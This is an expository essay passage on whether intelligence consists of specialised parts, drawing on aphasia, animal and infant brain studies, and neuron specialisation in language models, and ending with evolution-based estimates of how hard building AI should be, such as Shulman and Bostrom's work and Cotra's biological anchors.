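A scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task needs them. Brain damage provides a better test. Fedorenko and colleagues review cases of severe *aphasia*, the loss of language through brain damage, in which people could still do arithmetic, make plans, find their way around and understand what others believed. In 2002 Rosemary Varley described two such people who could find the faulty part in a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated chain of devices.

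Fedorenko and colleagues also point to the reverse pattern, in which language survives better than other abilities. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often speak fluently despite an intellectual disability. Fedorenko and colleagues cite Down syndrome as well, but it is a weaker example because many people with it have marked difficulty with grammar.

Logic is a harder test, because many philosophers have thought it depends on language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied two men who had lost most of their language in their forties. Neither could reliably tell who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them how a hidden rule changed lists of numbers, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and asked them to apply the rule to a new list. One man worked out 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about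 as well as healthy people of similar age. On a test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

The team also scanned healthy adults. The language areas responded only slightly more when people were discovering a rule than when they were applying one, and no more to hard deductions than to easy ones. Discovering rules and solving shape puzzles engaged the multiple-demand network, but verbal deduction engaged other frontal and parietal areas, so reasoning may have several parts.

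Some researchers dispute that language and thought are separate. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), a study of native signers, raises the objection that people may silently use language in tests without words, such as arranging pictures into a story. *Uncovering hidden pathways* (2026) adds that people with aphasia after a stroke often have trouble with working memory and mental flexibility.

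These additional problems are weak evidence that thought needs language, because a stroke that damages the language areas can also damage neighbouring ones. A few people who reason well with very little language are more informative than many who have lost both abilities. The two men's scores also make it unlikely that shape puzzles depend on grammar. But both men had used language for more than forty years, and it may have helped them develop ways of thinking that later worked without it.

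According to Fedorenko and colleagues, deaf people who grow up without a spoken or signed language can still learn mathematics and reason about relations, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. A woman known as Chelsea, who was deaf from birth, first encountered language at the age of 32. She did well on a number of visual and spatial tests but poorly on reasoning tests, including one on completing patterns of shapes. People in her position also miss years of schooling and conversation, so her difficulties may come from missing what others learn through language rather than from lacking language itself. Either way, two systems that work separately in an adult may have depended on each other during childhood.

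### Rewired ferrets, blindness and hidden faces

Beginning in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the auditory cortex then developed groups of cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, in a pattern like that of normal visual cortex. The researchers trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway, but did much worse after the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed too.

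Makin and Krakauer disagree with the many people who take this as proof that a piece of cortex can do whatever job its input requires. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so the experiment did not show that they could use their new map of angles to see shapes. Visual and auditory cortex also have similar circuits to begin with, and the frontal lobes might not have adapted so well. The auditory thalamus also kept the normal organisation of its cells, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging and tractography* (2012).

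The visual cortex of people born blind becomes active when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over this area doubled their reading errors. But the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex had simply taken over some of the processing of touch. Makin and Krakauer add that the responses come mostly from higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch in sighted people. Blindness may therefore strengthen connections that everyone has.

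Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, describe a more direct test of whether a specialised area needs experience. Their group raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. Their carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Scans then found no face areas in these macaques, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. They looked at hands more than at faces, whereas normally raised monkeys prefer faces. Even after they began seeing faces, their face areas never became as strong as usual.

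Experience can also create areas that evolution could not have prepared for. Arcaro and Livingstone report that young monkeys who learned to tell human symbols apart developed areas that responded to those symbols. Children who play a lot of Pokémon develop areas that respond to its characters.

### What infants start with

Experience alone does not explain why these areas appear in similar places in different individuals. Arcaro and Livingstone think maps that exist at birth explain it. In newborn macaques and humans, neighbouring points in the visual cortex already represent neighbouring points in the field of view, and connections formed before birth link a series of these maps. Cells that represent the centre of gaze tend to respond more strongly to small, curved shapes, while those that represent the edges of the field of view tend to respond more strongly to long, straight ones. Faces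 are full of curves and people usually look straight at them, so face areas develop where the cortex already responds more strongly to curves.

In a 2016 study, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children's brains at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in each child's brain at five predicted where that child's reading area would appear.

In infants of three to six months, areas that are face-selective in adults already respond more to films of faces than to films of scenes. This could mean that face areas are innate, or that they develop through experience, since infants of three months have already spent many hours looking at faces. Movement and simple visual features could also explain the difference. Arcaro and Livingstone suspect that these caused a similar difference in infant macaques that did not yet distinguish faces from objects. People born blind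 also have face-selective responses in the temporal lobe, so seeing faces cannot be the only way to develop them.

Language after early brain damage is further evidence of an inherited layout. When a stroke around the time of birth damages the left hemisphere, some children develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer point out that these areas normally contribute to language, and that damage to the right hemisphere at this age can also impair it. If any part of the cortex could take on any function, language would not need to move to these matching areas.

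### A uniform cortex or built-in differences

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, performs the same basic operation. The sheet consists of similar columns of cells, and he thought its areas do different jobs mainly because they have different connections.

Jacob Cannell developed this idea in a 2015 LessWrong essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, as an alternative to Cosmides and Tooby's massive modularity. He argues that a brain inherits its learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns everything else. Part of his argument is the genomic bottleneck, meaning that a small genome has little room to specify many separate mechanisms.

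Cannell also cites the ferrets, as well as blind people who perceive their surroundings through a device on the tongue or find their way by clicking and processing the echoes partly in their visual cortex. He suggests that a uniform cortex could carry out so many different tasks because the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, learn to pass information between its areas as each task requires.

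Cannell notes that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when they train on suitable data, and one of his arguments is that this proves the brain has one learning algorithm. But because many algorithms produce these features, finding them in the cortex doesn't show which algorithm it uses, or whether all its areas use the same one.

Makin and Krakauer take nearly the opposite view, that inherited structure limits what each area can do throughout life, even in infancy, and that learning strengthens or weakens abilities an area already has. Some anatomical evidence supports this view. The layer that receives most of the input to visual cortex is thick there but barely visible in motor cortex, and neurons in the prefrontal cortex have far more connections than those in primary visual cortex.

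These findings best fit an inherited layout that learning builds on, as Arcaro and Livingstone propose. Monkeys need experience of faces to develop normal face areas, so genes alone do not produce those areas. But the areas develop in predictable places, and after early damage language moves only to certain other places, so experience alone does not determine the layout. This arrangement would also need much less design information than a separate plan for each specialised area.

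### A learning cortex with innate steering

In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which is an innate source of goals. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it inherits its structure but starts with no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its inherited circuits produce hunger, pain, fear and the beginnings of social feeling. They also supply rewards and direct attention, which affects what the rest of the brain learns.

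Newly hatched chicks show how this could work. Even after hatching in the dark, they tend to approach objects that have something like a head and neck. Another part of the brain then learns what the object looks like, normally their mother. Newborn primates also prefer face-like patterns, although newborn macaques have no face areas yet. A crude detector outside the cortex could make them look at faces, and the cortex could learn from what they see. The macaques raised without faces complicate this account. After a year they looked more at hands, so experience can evidently override an inborn preference for faces, if there is one.

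On Byrnes's view, a small genetic change to the steering subsystem could produce a large new specialisation elsewhere in the brain. Suppose such a change made human infants find voices and faces slightly more rewarding than ape infants do. They would pay more attention to people and learn different things, and their cortex might develop a language network. A scan would show the network far from the circuits that evolution had changed. Nobody has shown that language began this way, and chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to talk, so other changes must have mattered. But the possibility makes an ability's location in the adult brain less reliable evidence of what evolution changed.

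### Shared regions and correlated test scores

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on 11 kinds of task, including vision, memory, language and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 kinds. Anderson also found that abilities which probably evolved later tend to use more widely scattered regions, and that language uses the most scattered. He explains this through *neural reuse*, the idea that evolution can combine old circuits instead of building a new one. By the time a late ability evolves, the brain already has many useful circuits to combine.

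This would be a serious problem for the third premise, because changing a circuit that serves nine kinds of task would affect all of them. However, Anderson's regions were large, and most of the experiments averaged data from many brains. The variation that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that one such region could contain part of the language network and part of the multiple-demand network side by side. Studies that locate the networks in each person find much less sharing between language and other abilities, but a lot of sharing within the multiple-demand network, which people use for tasks as different as arithmetic and reading computer code.

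Scores on mental tests also suggest that different abilities share parts. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different tests correlate positively, and hundreds of studies have since found this for almost all such tests. A single general factor typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

If one general mechanism is responsible, the multiple-demand network is a plausible candidate, because damage to it lowers people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations do not require a general mechanism. Suppose the brain has N independent components, all equally variable, and each test score is the sum of k of them chosen at random. Two tests share k<sup>2</sup>/N components on average, so their expected correlation is

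r = (k<sup>2</sup>/N) / k = k/N.

If each test uses 40 of 100 components, the average correlation is 0.4, even though no component contributes to every test. Separate parts can also vary together because the same influences affect their growth. For example, people with long arms tend to have long legs.

Twin studies suggest that many of the genes that affect one mental ability also affect others. This makes it harder for selection to improve one ability alone. But the genes that vary among living people may not be the ones that changed when the human line evolved, so twin studies give only indirect evidence about what evolution added.

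### Whether evolution added the recent part separately

Language is a good test of the third premise because it is distinctively human and clearly specialised in adults. Kean and colleagues note that the language network does not overlap with those for music, facial expressions or reasoning, although one might have expected language to take over older brain machinery. They leave open whether language and logic are separate because the two make different demands on the brain or because of an accident of evolution.

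Comparing humans with monkeys gives more direct evidence of what changed. In 2014 Franz-Xaver Neubert and colleagues studied the connections of the lower side of the frontal lobe, which includes areas important for language, in 25 people and 25 macaques. Of the 12 areas they identified in humans, all but one, near the very front, had similar connections to matching areas in macaques. But areas towards the back of the region interacted with hearing areas quite differently in the two species. This fits the idea that evolution adapted old areas for language partly by changing their connections. However, macaques are more distant relatives of humans than chimpanzees are, so some of the differences may be older than the human line.

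Adult brains therefore give good evidence that language and much of reasoning can work separately once both have developed. They do not show that evolution added either one as a separate part, because the areas for reading are also specialised and evolution did not add those.

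## Whether trained networks develop specialised parts by themselves

Learning shapes much of the specialisation in an adult brain, but inherited wiring guides that learning, and researchers can rarely study one without the other. The effect of learning is easier to isolate in artificial neural networks, because engineers usually give them no separate parts for grammar, arithmetic or social reasoning. If training produces such parts anyway, a designer does not have to find and assemble the long list of programs that Tooby thought intelligence requires.

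### Early examples

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites two early cases. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on both faces and objects, and the networks developed a separate part for each. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, on many tasks. Some groups of units became active during only one task.

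In both cases the researchers had already divided the work into separate tasks. A language model is first trained on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, so nobody has separated the different kinds of thinking in advance.

### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Han and colleagues studied six language models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models attempted 46 tasks in four domains, which match the brain's networks for language, solving difficult problems, physical reasoning and thinking about other people's minds. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning.

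Each task uses pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In a physical pair, someone drops either a hollow rubber duck or a heavy iron chain into water, and the model has to predict whether it floats. In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to predict how he feels.

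An artificial neuron computes a number, its *activation*, and passes it on to later parts of the network. To find out whether a neuron matters for a task, a researcher can copy its activation from one problem into the other and see whether the answer changes. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind that Han and colleagues studied, so testing them one by one would take too long. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. The score of neuron i is

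score<sub>i</sub> = (z<sub>i</sub> − z′<sub>i</sub>) × g<sub>i</sub>,

where z<sub>i</sub> is its activation on the original problem, z′<sub>i</sub> is its activation on the alternative, and g<sub>i</sub> is how much a small increase in its activation strengthens the model's preference for the original answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 0.4. A neuron that reacts strongly to the plural but has no effect on the verb scores 0.

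For each task, Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons.

### Overlap and damage

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Arithmetic and computer code, which engage the same brain network in humans, shared far more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning did. The specialised neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers of the models, though language neurons were also common in early layers.

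An *ablation* experiment then tested whether the models used these neurons. Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task, such as addition, and changed their activations while the model did another task, such as predicting a program's output. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the program, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer if it relies on that neuron. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

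| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

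Language was the most separate domain. Social reasoning was the least certain, because the difference between its two accuracy losses was not statistically significant.

Both versions of an arithmetic problem have the same grammar, which is a weakness of this ablation method. Language neurons may have nearly the same activations on both, so swapping those activations would do little harm even if the model needed the neurons for arithmetic. Han and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Without its language neurons, the model lost 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on the others, so the separation does not depend on the swapping method.

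They also asked this model how days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. When they switched off a larger set of language neurons, it still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they switched off physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

### The comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the pattern could come from the tasks rather than from how the models solve them. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. It solved 77 per cent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in each reasoning domain, where guessing would solve 25 per cent. It usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair.

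GPT-2's neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning, so the tasks and the method do not produce the full pattern by themselves. This comparison does not show that specialisation helps a model to reason, because GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, and attribution patching detects little in a model that hardly distinguishes the two problems.

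### Interference as an explanation

Specialisation appears in language models even though their training includes no penalty for active neurons. Some neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise to save energy, since the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy and can use less by activating only a few neurons for each task. Han and colleagues conclude that pressure to save energy is not necessary to explain specialisation, although it may still have contributed to it in brains.

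They propose that specialisation prevents *interference*, which can happen in two ways. The first is during processing. Someone predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may need to rule out suspects by logic, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the information could get mixed up.

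The second is during learning, when a change that improves one ability can damage another. A short calculation shows when this happens. If a network takes a small training step to reduce its error on task A, its error on task B changes by about

ΔL<sub>B</sub> ≈ −η (g<sub>A</sub> · g<sub>B</sub>),

where η is the size of the step, and g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>B</sub> list how strongly each connection affects the error on each task. If the two tasks need opposite changes to the same connections, the product g<sub>A</sub> · g<sub>B</sub> is negative and the error on B rises. If they depend on different connections, it is zero and B is unaffected. If they need similar changes, it is positive and practising A also improves B.

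Interference should therefore lead a network to use separate parts for tasks that need conflicting changes, while tasks that benefit from the same changes can share parts. This fits the finding that arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words use many of the same neurons. But Han and colleagues infer interference from the pattern and have not tested it directly. Researchers could do so by training similar models on text that mixes several kinds of reasoning and on text that keeps them apart, then comparing how far each model specialises.

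### How separate the parts are

An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23 per cent of their selected neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for sets chosen at random. A domain is therefore more like a family of partly related circuits than a single module, and different domains also share some neurons. Brain scans could miss such differences within a network, because each voxel combines the signals of many neurons.

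The separation is also weaker outside the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with this larger set lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 in other domains. An engineer who tried to remove everything the model uses for physical reasoning would also damage many of its other abilities.

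The four domains came from brain research, but nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks, so matching the tasks to brain networks is partly a guess. Han and colleagues also had a program group the tasks by neuron overlap alone, and its groups largely matched the four domains. This is good evidence that the domains are not arbitrary, although the researchers had told the program to find four groups.

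Similar wording may account for part of the result. In seven of the nine physical tasks, for instance, two solved examples come before the question. Han and colleagues used several measures of similarity between prompts to separate the effect of wording from the effect of domain. When they used the measure designed to compare the meanings of whole sentences, the remaining effect of domain was about a third as large as with the other measures, though still statistically significant.

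Han and colleagues liken the similarity between models and brains to convergent evolution, such as the separate origins of wings in bats and birds. The comparison has a further limit, because language models learned from text that people wrote. If people tend to write about physics, feelings and arithmetic in different ways, a model could pick up these divisions from the text. The results show that a network can become specialised without inheriting separate modules, but they don't show that any intelligent system would divide its work as humans do.

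### Mixed results from other methods

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a test from neuroscience to compare how units in language models responded to sentences and to made-up words, and selected the 1 per cent whose responses differed most. When they set these units to zero, the models could no longer write sensible text. One continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfool", but when random units were removed instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

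A search for units specialised for language succeeded in all ten models tested, but similar searches found units specialised for difficult problems in only three models and for social reasoning in only four. Removing the language units also made the models fail at every task presented in words. Researchers can use problems without words to test whether people with severe aphasia can still reason, but they could not do this with these models, which took only text.

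A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found that removing the units selected for mathematics or social reasoning reduced performance no more than removing random units. Removing the mathematics units even impaired social reasoning more than removing the social-reasoning units did. A unit can respond strongly during a task without helping to solve it, so selecting units by their responses may miss the relevant ones. Attribution patching avoids this problem by also accounting for each unit's effect on the answer.

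In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) also criticise AlKhamissi and colleagues' language result. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever their function. The activations of these units are also likely to differ greatly between sentences and made-up words, so AlKhamissi and colleagues may have removed them by accident.

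Hanna and colleagues looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. They compared grammar and word-meaning tasks with tasks such as tracking objects and recalling capital cities, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for two language tasks typically overlapped by 15 per cent, and those for a language task and one of the other tasks by 11 per cent, so there was no clear language network.

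They then tested whether the circuit for one task could do another, on a scale where 0 means no success and 1 means matching the whole model. The median score was 0.11 between two language tasks and 0.14 between two of the other tasks. When the two tasks came from different groups, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group supplied the circuit. This suggests some separation, but even circuits from the same group were poor substitutes for one another.

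The clearer result from Han and colleagues may reflect their larger models, their finer division of reasoning or their focus on the most important neurons. Other studies suggest that the amount of sharing depends on which abilities researchers compare. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found that several kinds of grammatical agreement depend on shared units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). Franke (2026) reports evidence that models use shared mechanisms to infer what people think and what their remarks imply (*On Emergent Social World Models*). These two abilities also share some brain areas in humans.

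### Dividing a model into experts

Many recent language models have separate parts by design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Engineers adopted this design mainly to save computation, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. They do not usually assign jobs to the experts, so any specialisation again comes from training.

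Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether such experts form modules in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. The model has 128 experts and uses eight of them at a time, plus one that is always active. For each of six domains (mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they picked the 16 experts most associated with it. They announced their predictions before the test, then switched off each group. A group counted as a module if switching it off harmed its own domain more than switching off random experts did, and if the worst side effect was at most a third of the main effect.

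Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's *perplexity* on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, and had much less effect on other languages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. The Spanish group passed on one collection of texts, but on another, removing it also made the model worse at Arabic. Switching off the mathematics group lowered scores by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 on general questions, although these tests were small.

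Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. Command A+ may not be typical, because experts for languages and experts for tasks were more clearly distinct in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model. Still, Command A+ shows that building a model from separate parts does not guarantee that each part has a separate job. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding, because a group of 16 experts is a far larger part of a model than the top 0.1 per cent of neurons.

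### Assigning the experts their jobs

Engineers can also decide in advance what each expert should do. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) built a model, MiCRo, with four experts in each layer. One is for language, one for logic and one for social reasoning. The fourth, for knowledge of the world, is modelled on a brain network that is active when people remember, daydream or follow a long story.

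Researchers started with an ordinary pretrained language model and divided its layers into experts. They trained each expert on a small set of examples from its own domain, then trained the router to choose among the experts, and finally trained the whole model on a large general dataset. The experts remained specialised after this last stage. The router sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert, and removing that expert greatly lowered scores on mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved them.

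This design makes a model easier to understand and control. A user can, for example, make it favour social over logical reasoning by changing which experts it uses. On reasoning tests, MiCRo matched or beat two comparable models, one with no experts and one whose experts had no brain-like roles. Its choices in psychological experiments were also more like those of humans.

MiCRo's gains in reasoning were inconsistent, and some general tests drew on several experts at once. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) also reported that the standard brain-research test for social reasoning did not identify the social expert in an earlier version, perhaps because the test used too few examples. The main published results come from models with about one and three billion parameters, so they do not show whether assigned roles would help much larger models. Because MiCRo acquired most of its abilities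 before it had any experts, it shows that engineers can reorganise what a general learner has learned, but leaves open whether they can build those abilities by designing the parts.

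## What evolutionary history says about how hard the search was

The fifth premise of the original argument is that if something was a small addition for evolution, engineers can feasibly find it. Natural selection is the only process that has produced human intelligence without learning from people, so its history is the most direct evidence of how hard the search is. But people can study that history only on a planet where the search succeeded, which can make success look more likely than it was.

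### Two arguments from evolution

Hans Moravec and David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible before people built aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, analyzed this reasoning most fully and found two arguments in it. Both arguments start from the claim that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, because it did evolve.

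The *argument from problem difficulty* adds that a problem that was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers either, so they will probably solve it before long. It makes no assumption about how they will do so. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the step from evolution to engineers needs separate evidence about how good engineers are. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the argument, because engineers might solve even problems that evolution could not. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation.

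The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* instead adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Engineers would not have to understand intelligence, but they would need enormous computing power.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. They left out the evolution that came before nervous systems, since building AI on an electronic computer does not require reinventing the chemistry of the cell.

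| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Neurons in each insect | 10<sup>5</sup>, as in a fruit fly |
| Neurons in all animals | 10<sup>25</sup>, allowing ten times as many as in insects alone |
| Period to simulate | 1 billion years, compressed into one year |
| Arithmetic operations per second to simulate one neuron | 1,000 for a very simple model, 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one |

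More detailed models of a neuron would need up to 10,000 times as much computation as the realistic one, and models that treat groups of neurons together could need a thousandth as much as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would have to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second for a year. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because even one operation per neuron per second, the least demanding case they describe, gives 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 10<sup>34</sup>.

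The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, the supercomputer would reach only 10<sup>31</sup> operations per second after a century. The argument therefore depends on doing the search much more efficiently than nature did.

That should be possible, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, so selection often favoured smaller ones. Mutations that always kill keep recurring in nature, whereas a programmer could stop testing them. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that nobody knows which. Their estimate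 also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. An abstract world of games or theorems might be enough and would take little computation, but a physically accurate copy of nature would take far too much to be feasible.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

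Her *evolution anchor* is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed the typical animal was a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> alive at any time, nematodes would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>41</sup> operations over about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

The *genome anchor* is closer to the idea that a brain's inherited design is short. It is based on the assumption that engineers could search among compact designs, as evolution did, and would need to set only about as many numbers as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. Testing each design would still require running a brain-sized system through years of simulated experience, so the total is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon write a program that turns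 so few numbers into a working mind. She also noted that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost, a couple of million dollars should have bought a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, but nobody had such a model in 2020.

| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020 | about 10<sup>23</sup> |
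| Genome anchor | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom's range, over a full year | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Cotra gave each of these two anchors a weight of only 10 per cent. She expected engineers to do better than evolution, partly because they had already done so on narrow tasks. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, fewer than the evolution anchor's estimate for one second of animal life.

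Later work has treated the evolution anchor mainly as an upper limit. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support if living things used it as efficiently as the human body does. They arrived at a maximum of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations, somewhat below Cotra's figure. They had first hoped to pursue Nuño Sempere's objection that simulating the animals' environment might take a great deal of computation, but made little progress. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the whole method as a way to set limits on a forecast.

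Cotra's forecast was too slow. It gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the writer Scott Alexander. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander blames the estimated rate of progress more than the anchors. Cotra expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. He also says the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the method altogether because he saw no reason to trust the anchors and expected new ideas to make them irrelevant.

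The computation used in training has grown about 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, which would bring it to around 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026. That is still hundreds of trillions of times less than the evolution anchor. Engineers evidently did not need to rerun evolution to build language models, although these models had human text to learn from.

### Why success on Earth proves little

Suppose that life exists on a million planets. On one theory, human-level intelligence evolves on a tenth of them, and on another it evolves on just one. Either way, any species able to ask how likely this was will find that it happened on its own planet. Because of this *observation selection effect*, the fact that intelligence evolved on a species' own planet does not show how likely it was to evolve.

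Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. A thinking species could easily live on a planet where no animal had evolved sonar, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar is not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Human existence does not provide the same kind of evidence about intelligence, because only humans or a species like them could ask how hard intelligence is to evolve.

The effect could undermine both arguments from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case in which intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Someone who simulated the history of one planet would then almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and would have to simulate a vast number of planets to succeed once.

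### Two rules that disagree

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room, and you find that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Before seeing your room number, you think heads and tails are equally likely. After seeing a low number, you favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails.

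Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence that many people exist, so you start out favouring tails by 100 to 1. Seeing your low number cancels this out, and you end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

Self-Sampling and Self-Indication differ more when applied to evolution. On both theories about the million planets, 100 per cent of thinking species live where intelligence evolved. Only that proportion matters under Self-Sampling, so our existence favours neither theory. Under Self-Indication, what matters is the number of thinking species, which is 100,000 if intelligence evolves easily and one on the other theory, so our existence favours the theory that it evolves easily by 100,000 to 1.

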